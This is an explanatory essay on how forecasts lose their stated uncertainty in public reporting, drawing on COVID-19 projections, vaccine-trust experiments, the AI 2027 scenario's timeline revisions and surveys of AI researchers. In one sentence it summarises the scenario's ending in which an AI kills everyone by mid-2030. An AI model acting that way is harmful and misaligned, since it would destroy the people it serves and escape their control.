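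*A Case Study in Model Failure* (2020) evaluates four models' forecasts of daily deaths in New York State between 25 March and 5 June. Only 10.2% of the predictions came within 10% of the recorded figure, regardless of how far ahead they were made. The Los Alamos National Laboratory's prediction intervals came closest to containing the recorded figure 95% of the time. The IHME's predictions of how many intensive care beds the state would need were highly inaccurate until early May, when the wave was already receding.

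These checks measured accuracy, not trust, but they show how hard it is to set accurate intervals. Specialists had new data every day and were forecasting a few weeks ahead, yet the outcome fell outside their intervals more than half the time. AI forecasters have much less evidence to work with.

### Four thousand deaths a day

On 31 October 2020 the UK government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, presented slides at a televised press conference. One projection showed that deaths could reach 4,000 a day unless the government acted. The prime minister then announced new restrictions for England from 5 November.

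Critics attacked the figure, and the Office for Statistics Regulation intervened. It complained that outsiders could not examine the projection, not that the projection was wrong. In *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*, it objected that the government published the sources for the slides three days after the slides themselves. The prime minister had also referred to the "reasonable worst-case scenario", a model meant for operational planning, though the government had not openly shared the model's data and assumptions. The regulator wanted governments to publish a model's outputs, methods and main assumptions when they cite it in public.

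On 5 November, the regulator's director general, Ed Humpherson, warned Vallance that late or missing information could "confuse the public and undermine confidence in the statistics" (*Ed Humpherson to Sir Patrick Vallance*). He was worried about trust in the statistics, whereas critics of a forecast usually worry about trust in the experts. Vallance agreed that publishing data promptly was very important, and expressed "regret" if the handling of the data had caused public concern (Osborne, 2020, *Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of ‘reasonable worst-case scenario’*). On 9 November, Lord Lilley asked ministers in the House of Lords about reports that the government had reissued its charts of projected deaths (Hansard, 2020, *Covid-19*).

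As with the Himalayan glaciers, the damage came when people examined the basis for the figure. They didn't have to wait for the winter to see whether 4,000 people a day would die, and they could never have found out what would have happened without the new restrictions, which started within a week.

In September, many people accused Whitty of exaggerating when he suggested that there could be 200 deaths a day by mid-November, but his forecast turned out to be slightly too low. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the ONS release on deaths registered* (2020) quotes the microbiologist Simon Clarke pointing out that the figures for the last week of October already showed 1,397 deaths, or almost exactly 200 a day, about two weeks earlier than Whitty had suggested.

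### A vaccine that worked less well than announced

The three forecasts show how a number can lose its conditions and its range, but not whether a range would have saved anyone's reputation. An experiment on vaccines tests that more directly. For *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues recruited 328 British adults online in November 2020, before most people had heard how well any COVID-19 vaccine worked. They asked participants to imagine a government health representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine on the news, and randomly assigned each person one of two versions of the announcement.

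In the certain version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective, that it would significantly reduce infections and that the government would be able to lift restrictions. In the uncertain version, the representative said that the vaccine was "between 50% and 70% effective", that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate and that the vaccine would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then read that a week later they had found the most reliable research, which put the vaccine's effectiveness nearer to 40%.

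Participants rated their trust in the representative from 1 to 5 after the announcement and again after the bad news. Those who heard the uncertain version initially trusted the representative as much as those who heard the certain version. Trust then fell in both groups, but it fell further in the group that had heard the certain version. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations, a small to medium effect by psychologists' standards. An appendix to the draft that Batteux and colleagues sent to reviewers gives the difference as about 0.32 points on the five-point scale.

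The published article shows each group's average only on a graph, but the falls in trust can be estimated from its statistics. If the groups were the same size, trust fell by roughly 0.9 points after the certain announcement and a little over half a point after the uncertain one. So the range, with the wording around it, reduced the loss by about a third.

The range missed too, since 40% lies outside 50% to 70%, so the trial tests the fourth premise, that missing with an exact figure reduces trust more than missing with an interval. The interval did better, as in McMahon's fan chart experiment, but this trial measured trust itself. The benefit was much smaller than Yaniv and Foster's normalised error would suggest. On that measure, the range scores 1 and the bare figure, treated as one percentage point wide, scores 20, but the group that heard the bare figure lost only about 1.6 times as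 much trust as the group that heard the range.

It isn't clear that the range itself limited the loss of trust. The uncertain announcement also contained an explanation and more cautious promises, and Batteux and colleagues say they can't separate their effects. Someone who heard that restrictions would end, and then that the vaccine was weaker than announced, had more than one reason to feel let down. Participants also only imagined the delay between announcement and correction, so they had no time to forget what the representative had said, whereas most people will have forgotten a 2023 forecast of AGI by 2030.

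The speaker was a politician's representative with something to promote. Before the experiment, participants rated their trust in the government's handling of the crisis at only 2.13 out of 5. The researchers suggest participants may have felt misled into getting vaccinated. This makes the trial more relevant to AI company heads than the adviser experiments were.

In December 2020, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns surveyed 2,165 British adults for *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*. They gave everyone the same estimate of how effective or how safe a hypothetical vaccine was, and showed some people a confidence interval as well. They then presented later data that were worse than the estimate but just inside the interval. People who had seen the interval reacted less negatively, both in their opinion of the vaccine and in their intention to have it. Before the later data were presented,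 showing the interval had not significantly reduced belief in the figures or willingness to be vaccinated.

Here the interval was right, and it protected trust in the number. Stedtnitz and colleagues did not focus on trust in the source, so this is only indirect evidence about a forecaster's reputation. They report that earlier reviews found people mind uncertainty least when it comes from gaps in the data and most when it comes from disagreement among experts. The uncertainty about vaccines came mostly from gaps in the data. Experts disagree widely about AGI, so the public may be less accepting of a wide interval for AGI than of one for a vaccine.

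A certain forecast that proves wrong can damage trust in the speaker more than support for what the speaker is promoting. After the bad news in the Batteux trial, people who had heard the certain announcement became less willing to have the vaccine, but the gap between the groups (0.20 standard deviations) was smaller than the gap in trust and not quite statistically significant. In a working paper on investment that Batteux and colleagues cite, forecasters who had ignored uncertainty seemed less trustworthy once they were wrong, but investors kept their money in. Similarly, people may stop trusting someone who predicted AGI by 2027 without changing what they think about AI.

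### The short-term case for sounding sure

Some experiments found that playing down uncertainty persuades people, at least at first. In May and June 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 American adults on reactions to different ways of talking about COVID-19 models. Cornell University's *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020) reports that alarming messages about worst cases raised support for using the models to guide policy by 21%. The increase came mainly from people with less scientific knowledge. Dolan (2020), in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*, adds that messages acknowledging uncertainty persuaded fewer people than messages presenting the outcome as fixed.

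This is a problem for the fifth premise, that forecasters can give intervals without a greater loss elsewhere. A forecaster who wants governments to prepare for AGI might reasonably prefer the message that moves people now. The vaccine studies found no such loss, but they compared a number with a range. Kreps and Kriner compared a nuanced message with a frightening one, so the effect they found may have come more from fear than from certainty.

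Kreps and Kriner still advise against sounding sure, because they found that people trusted science less after reading that scientists had reversed a projection. Kriner warned that alarming messages could rally support in the short term but prove "detrimental in the long run". The headline of the Cornell release goes further than the experiments. Stedtnitz and colleagues describe the test of revised death tolls as a "one-shot" study, so it couldn't show whether people who had heard about the uncertainty beforehand would have minded the revision less. The claim that sounding sure reduces trust later combines a result about alarming messages with a separate result about reversals. Kreps and Kriner did not show that the claim is true, though it probably is, given what Batteux and colleagues found.

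Their most surprising result was that the effect of criticism depended on who made it. Reading that some Republican governors had questioned the models' accuracy did little harm, apparently because people expected it, and it even made Democrats more supportive of the models. Reading the same about Democratic governors reduced support for science. When the researchers showed people a real quotation from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaging the models, support for using them to guide reopening fell by 13%. If this carries over to AI, a missed date may do the most harm when people who normally take AGI seriously mock it, while mockery from long-standing sceptics will change few minds.

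### Forecasts, policy and party

Mills and St. Clair (2025) write in *The Strange New Politics of Science* that Americans' trust in science has recently declined, after half a century in which they had more confidence in science than in most major institutions. They also write that a new political divide has opened over science. In 2021, Gallup found that 79% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in science.

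Forecasts alone can't explain the partisan gap in trust, because both parties heard the same ones. In *Political polarization of trust in science*, Hyde (2026) argues that trust and distrust have both increased since the pandemic, continuing a long-running political polarisation, and that there has been no general collapse in trust. Hyde thinks the underlying problem is that people misunderstand how science works, which leaves room for ideology to decide whom they trust. A person who expects scientists to be certain will see a revision from 60,000 to 134,475 forecast deaths as a failure, and politics may decide whether they think it was an honest mistake.

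*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023) tested the effect of learning that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Donald Trump's supporters who learned of the endorsement rated American scientists in general as less well informed and more biased than Trump supporters who didn't. Their trust in *Nature* itself fell much more, while Biden's supporters hardly changed their views. A political endorsement can therefore lower trust in scientists even when no forecast has gone wrong.

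Communication probably played a part for some people. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines said that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of that group felt that important information was missing, including information about uncertainties, and about 91% blamed communication that they couldn't understand. The sample included only hesitant people, and people are not always good judges of why they changed their minds. The two complaints are also hard to address together, since adding the missing uncertainties can make a message harder to follow.

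Evidence from outside the United States and Europe is no clearer. *Trust in science during the COVID-19 pandemic*, published in 2026, surveyed internet users in South Africa. When asked, fewer than half mentioned any effect of the pandemic on their trust in science. Most who did described a fall or little change, and losses of trust were most common among people who trusted science least. Either the pandemic made them distrustful, or they already were and interpreted the pandemic in that light.

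No known study separates the effects of forecasts, policies and partisanship on the fall in trust, and doing so would be hard. The British public heard about the projection of 4,000 deaths a day and the lockdown at the same press conference, so someone who lost a restaurant that winter could blame the projection, the government or both. Australian borrowers had similar trouble separating the effect of a failed interest-rate forecast from that of higher mortgage payments.

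The effect of an interval on trust may depend on what people already believe. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, proposed that people whose beliefs fit the evidence would trust the evidence and its source less when a speaker mentioned uncertainty. On that hypothesis, someone who already expects AGI soon would trust "2031, but perhaps 2045" less than "2031". An average over the whole public could show no difference in trust even if this effect existed.

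## How AI 2027 became a prediction for 2027

During the pandemic, a projection could lose its assumptions and range as soon as it reached the headlines. AI 2027, the most discussed AI forecast of recent years, lost them more slowly, partly because its title included a year.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story, told in dated instalments, about how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that take over its programming and then its research, and by the end of 2027 it has superintelligence. The story has two endings. In one, people slow the technology down, and in the other the race continues and an AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

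The authors called AI 2027 their best guess, but said it was only one of many possible futures. They compared their task to predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027. They wrote in detail, choosing to be informative in Yaniv and Foster's terms, because they found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague" and because concrete predictions would let people work out years later who had been right.

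*AI 2027* succeeded at least in getting read. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, and it attracted a lot of attention among AI researchers and in the media. Nobody can say how much of that attention came from the year in the title.

### The milestones

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project give dates for several events, and much of the later confusion came from mixing them up. The earliest is usually the Automated Coder, which a leading AI company would sooner keep than its human software engineers. (The original scenario used a similar but slightly more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder.)

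The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, matches or beats the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work, and the AI Futures Project uses it as its definition of AGI. The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines superintelligence, a later milestone, as AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional.

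The date of one milestone is weak evidence for the date of another. An AI that can do all of a company's coding still needs what the group calls research taste, the judgement to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the group's simulations, the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes progress stalls until companies can build many more computers.

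### Where 2027 came from

The year in the title was Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI when the AI Futures Project began drafting the scenario in January 2024. The group has traced his forecasts back to 2018, when they implied a median of about 2070. By December 2022 the median had fallen to 2027. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028, but the scenario's date stayed the same.

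Lifland's median at publication was 2031, which included a year for AI to progress from superhuman coder to AGI. So both men thought AGI would probably come after 2027. That was only the group's mode, the single year they considered most likely.

Readers of AI 2027 could easily have missed that 2027 had been the modal year and that the medians were somewhat longer. The group added a note explaining this to the introduction on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, "to prevent misunderstandings".

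The table gives the main revisions. Only figures in the same column are comparable, because each column is about a different event.

| Date of forecast | AGI (Kokotajlo's median) | Automated Coder (Kokotajlo's median) | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | – | – |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Late 2029 | – |
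| April 2026 | About 18 months earlier than in January | Mid-2028 | – |
| August 2026 | – | November 2027 | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (all authors) | – | Likely in 2027 (all authors) |

Kokotajlo's dates moved later throughout 2025 and earlier throughout 2026. Lifland's moved the same way but were always later. Lifland's AGI median had moved from 2031 to January 2035 by the start of 2026. His median for an Automated Coder then moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 in April and to January 2030 in August.

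Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the April revision in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Their model relied on "time horizon" estimates from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of coding task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Time horizons had been growing faster than they expected, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

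He also shortened the tasks that an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80% reliability, from ones that take a person three years to ones that take one year. He made the change after being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though nothing had happened to settle which threshold was right. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so on a steady trend this change alone would bring the milestone forward by about six months.

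In August the AI Futures Project also clarified what its dates meant. It admitted that its supporting documents implied it was forecasting when milestones would actually arrive, while some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed that companies would go as fast as the technology allowed. From then on, all its forecasts assumed no deliberate slowdown, so the August figures are not fully comparable with some of the earlier ones. If governments force companies to slow down, the forecasts will be as hard to judge as the Imperial College projection of deaths without lockdowns.

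### The delay to 2034

At the end of December 2025, the group published a new model whose median date for full coding automation was three to five years later than that of the model behind *AI 2027*. Most of the difference came from changes to the modelling, particularly from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. Developments in AI since April contributed less.

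Newspapers reported the change in January. The Guardian's article, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It reported that autonomous coding was now likely in the early 2030s rather than 2027, and that the new date for superintelligence was 2034. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave the same dates and described a delay of about three years. The trade publication eWeek called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer" in *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026).

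The comparison between 2027 and 2034 was flawed because 2027 was a mode, while 2034 came from running the new model once with every input at its middle value, which doesn't necessarily give the mode or the median.

Several newspapers also wrongly attributed the 2034 date to Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were years earlier than Lifland's. The date came from Lifland's inputs, which the group's website loaded by default and let visitors change. The page identified them as Lifland's in its top left corner.

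A fair comparison would have used the same person, milestone and kind of summary for both dates. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved from 2028 to December 2030, which is about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of 2028. Lifland's moved by about three and a half years. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, and the Independent's figure of three years was close to the real one, but the seven-year gap between 2027 and 2034 was misleading.

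Both articles also contain evidence against their story. They quote a post by Kokotajlo saying that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". The Guardian's article adds that the team had called 2027 only its most likely year and that some members expected AGI later. The Independent quotes Kokotajlo's forecast of "around 2030" and then gives 2034 without explaining the difference. The Independent also presents the post as an explanation of the December model, although he wrote it in November.

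The version in the business magazine Inc. was much worse. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) says that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. Even the scenario's grimmer ending doesn't put extinction until 2030.

All these articles appeared before 2027 began, so the public read that the prediction had failed a year or more before anyone could know whether it had. Similarly, the public first heard of the prediction that the Himalayan glaciers would melt by 2035 when the IPCC withdrew the date.

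### The correction, and the title

Later in January, the group published a correction that listed articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror and explained the errors. The group said it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. It also accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, so a journalist who wanted to compare the same statistic across forecasts would have had to search for the numbers. The group changed the website to load Kokotajlo's inputs by default.

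One reader commented that uncertainty is hard to convey in the mass media because people understand it so differently. The reader suggested always using the same few words for the same probabilities, as intelligence analysts have tried to do. This might have clarified "most likely", which can mean either that a year is more likely than any other, even if still unlikely, or that it is more likely than not.

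The correction doesn't discuss the title, which probably did more damage than any wording in the text. Unlike a novel set in 2027, AI 2027 had the stated goal of predictive accuracy. Someone who knew only the title and the names of the forecasters would reasonably have concluded that they expected AGI in 2027. On the other hand, the title accurately describes a story whose main events happen in 2027, and a title explaining that 2027 was the most likely year but that AGI would probably arrive later would have had fewer readers.

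The group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. The year in this title is a target, but someone who has read only the two titles could easily think the group had pushed its forecast back by thirteen years.

The error kept spreading after the correction. On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), an article on a small news site, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median AGI date from 2027 to 2034 that January. He had actually moved it to December 2030. The 2034 date was for superintelligence and came from one run of a model with Lifland's inputs. The article was also out of date, because Kokotajlo had brought his forecasts forward twice by then.

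### How the scenario was doing

The detail in *AI 2027* made it easy to misread but also possible to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. For each measure, they estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

Overall, events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The scenario also had companies reaching a value of $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached it in October. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion. Most of the predictions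 without numbers, such as that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but struggle to find users, had come true roughly on time.

In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after the scenario was published. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so their model put the events later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

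The 65% pace estimate depends on the averaging method. The group's totals range from 58% to 66%, but averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figures. By August, with more data, it put the pace at 70% to 90%. It also listed the scenario's misses for mid-2026. As far as the group could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and AI companies' security was worse than in the story. The biggest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI, although the group wondered whether it had picked a bad survey to measure this.

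The forecasters graded their own predictions, which is a reason for some caution, but they published the calculations and chose the less flattering average. A more serious problem is that the average treats very different measures as equivalent. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. A company's revenue can be ahead of schedule even if this feedback has not begun. AI's effect on research was well behind the scenario. The group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, and its estimate for the end of 2025 was about what the scenario had assumed at the start.

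### The forecast moves back to 2027

The evidence on that measure changed in November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune"), an article on a Chinese news site, describes how METR reached its estimate. METR combined the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests into one index, which rose by about 15 points a year until around October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since. The new rate is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

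Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have, adding roughly 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1. That put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario on the kind of measure where it had been furthest behind.

Every author now forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, their version of AGI, would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They called for an urgent pause, first by the industry and then through an international agreement, though a pause would prevent anyone from finding out whether the forecast was right.

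Several calculations supported the new date. A simple extrapolation of AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, and one based on how much Anthropic's staff thought AI was speeding up their work gave mid-2028. Another method used the group's own model, which simulates many possible futures, and kept only those in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in these futures was February 2027.

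This last method deserves suspicion. In August the model assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive. The February date therefore comes from a small minority of the simulations. When something this unlikely happens, the model may be wrong, and if it is, the surviving simulations are not a good guide either. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had failed but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

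### When the full distribution is too narrow

The August distribution was published in full, with a probability for each date, but it still seems to have been too narrow. People who relied on it instead of a single date would probably still have been too confident about the timing.

The group had become more confident that month. It had three ways of estimating when an Automated Coder would arrive, based on METR's time horizons, how much AI was helping programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, so Kokotajlo narrowed his forecast slightly. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because all three fed into the same model and the same people had guessed the inputs. The group acknowledges in a footnote that it might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what it already thought.

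An event with a 4% chance should happen one time in twenty-five, so one surprise doesn't prove overprecision. This result may also be less surprising than it looks, because METR's estimate of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how hard the tests were assumed to be. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, its contribution is between about 1.1 and 2.5 times, and a figure near the bottom of that range would probably not have been a surprise under the model's forecast. The 80% was a guess that METR called very uncertain.

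Still, a forecast that moves this far in under three months was probably overconfident in August or is overconfident now. Kokotajlo's August interval for the Automated Coder, from January 2027 (10th percentile) to April 2030 (90th percentile), is far more informative than a single year, but it leaves out errors that the model doesn't allow for.

### The case against 2027

The economist Karthik Tadepalli had published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, and then had second thoughts.

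*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR studied only how far AI can automate AI research. People who expect AGI to take decades mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything. They think that step will need data from other fields that research inside an AI company can't supply. METR's report has no evidence on this, so it gives them no reason to change their minds.

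He also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR found that the computing power Anthropic uses to train its models couldn't explain it, but did not rule out the computing power used for experiments as a cause. A company with more productive researchers would want to give them more computers for experiments. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

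Tadepalli's third objection is to informal polls in which Anthropic's researchers reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models, a conclusion he thinks few of them would accept. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep using the newest models instead of an older one. This implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10% to 12%. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be only slightly larger.

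These are good reasons to doubt the 1.7 figure. The argument about experimental computing power is probably the strongest, because it doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own productivity. They are weaker reasons to doubt that progress has sped up at all. Even by Tadepalli's account, Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, and the group's simplest extrapolation requires only that the recent pace continue.

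In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility, and advised against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen that year, or only if they don't.

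### "Superintelligence next year"

Public accounts of the forecast soon dropped its details again, though some headlines were more careful than those of January. The Chinese article's headline names the right milestone and says only that it may come next year. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), on the military news site Defense One, cites experts as saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". This is hedged, but it replaces an AI that can do AI research with superintelligence and, like "as early as 2016" for the Arctic, gives only the early end of a range.

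Lifland and colleagues gave their own post a stronger headline than either, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The post itself gives a probability with a condition attached. "After all" also suggests that *AI 2027* had been a prediction for 2027, which the group had repeatedly denied in January.

Specialists also simplified the forecast. Tadepalli sums up the 35–65% chance of TED-AI as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, although the group treats the two as separate milestones and the lower end of its range is well under half. On 27 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave roughly a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. In his introduction to the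 episode, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year".

In the conversation itself, Kokotajlo said companies seemed close to fully automating AI research, and that this was "slightly more likely than not in 2027" but might happen in 2028 or 2029. Patel had opened by saying that Kokotajlo thought AI was likely to kill everyone within the next few years, and Kokotajlo began his answer by saying he didn't think so.

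## Researcher surveys that ran late and company dates that came early

*AI 2027* came with pages of published reasoning, but most people who have heard a date for AGI probably heard it in a headline about a survey of AI researchers or a remark by the head of an AI company. Both groups have been making forecasts long enough that some can now be checked against events. The surveys have mostly put events too late and the company leaders too early, so adjusting all the experts' forecasts in the same direction will make one of these errors worse.

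### How many answers become one year

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI fits a curve to each respondent's answers, then averages the curves' probabilities for each calendar year. The date newspapers report is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Suppose there are only three respondents, and their curves give these chances that a milestone will have arrived:

| Respondent | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2060 |
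|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Second | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Third | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Average | 38% | 50% | 59% |

The survey's date is 2050, but none of the three respondents gives the milestone exactly even odds by that year. The first expects it before 2040, the second gives it even odds by 2060, and the third expects it later still. If the analysts used the median answer for each year instead of the average, the date would be 2060.

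Adamczewski prefers the middle answer, though with very low confidence. How the analysts fit the curves also matters, but much less. Their curve has two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Switching to curves that match every answer exactly barely changes the overall result.

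### 2047 or 2116

The 2023 survey is the one that most people have heard of. AI Impacts, the research group that runs it, had answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 1,714 of the responses were to the question about automating every task, and 774 were to the one about automating every occupation. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the 50% dates as 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. (Adamczewski's figure for occupations, using the same method, is 2110.)

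Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, which has been more than sixty years in all three surveys. If respondents took the questions to describe the same event, the wording must be responsible. But the instructions also differed. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of that job may have led them to give later dates for the automation of all occupations.

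The survey also asked researchers to estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Analysts extrapolated from the answers to get a third estimate, a median of 19 years to human level, which is much closer to the 24 years from the tasks question than to the 93 from the occupations question. This makes the occupations date of 2116 look like the outlier, although the extrapolation is about single areas of AI and ignores any acceleration.

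Even within the tasks question, the answers depended on how it was asked. Respondents who named a year for each probability gave a 50% date 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers.

The dates also move between surveys. The date for tasks was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. It moved one year earlier over six years, then 13 years earlier in little more than one. But the later surveys put 15 of the 18 narrower milestones that appeared in the 2016 survey further off.

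VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* is a typical headline about the 2023 results. The article also mentions a 10% chance of this happening within three years. The 10% has become more interesting than the 50%, because 2027 is now weeks away and several well-informed forecasters think AI may be close to automating AI research. If it happened by then, that would not show that the respondents were badly wrong, since they gave it one chance in ten, but anyone who remembered only the 50% date of 2047 would think so.

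### A famous maths problem by 2054

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important unsolved problems in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing problem of that kind. The survey had more than 1,000 participants, and the median estimate was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

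In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The median forecast in the researcher survey was about 28 years late.

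The forecast missed by even more under the survey's own definition. The 2023 questionnaire counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to, and AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from one survey to the next. A lab that proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 could evidently have done it within a year of November 2025, so the milestone was feasible less than a year after researchers put it three decades away.

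The 2023 survey was off by decades even if the Riemann proof is excluded. The proof may not qualify because the questionnaire asked for a solution "without more input from humans", and Alpöge, in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, described guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. But the question accepted any long-standing problem from a list and named the Millennium problems only as an example. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), AI had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics by July 2026. These included work on the unit distance problem, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

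A median date allows for early arrival, but little of the probability would normally lie so close to the start. If researchers had thought the chance was the same every year, a 50% chance by the middle of 2054 would imply a little over 2% a year, and only about 4% by November 2026. The survey's real curve will have a different shape, so these figures are a rough guide to how surprised its respondents should be.

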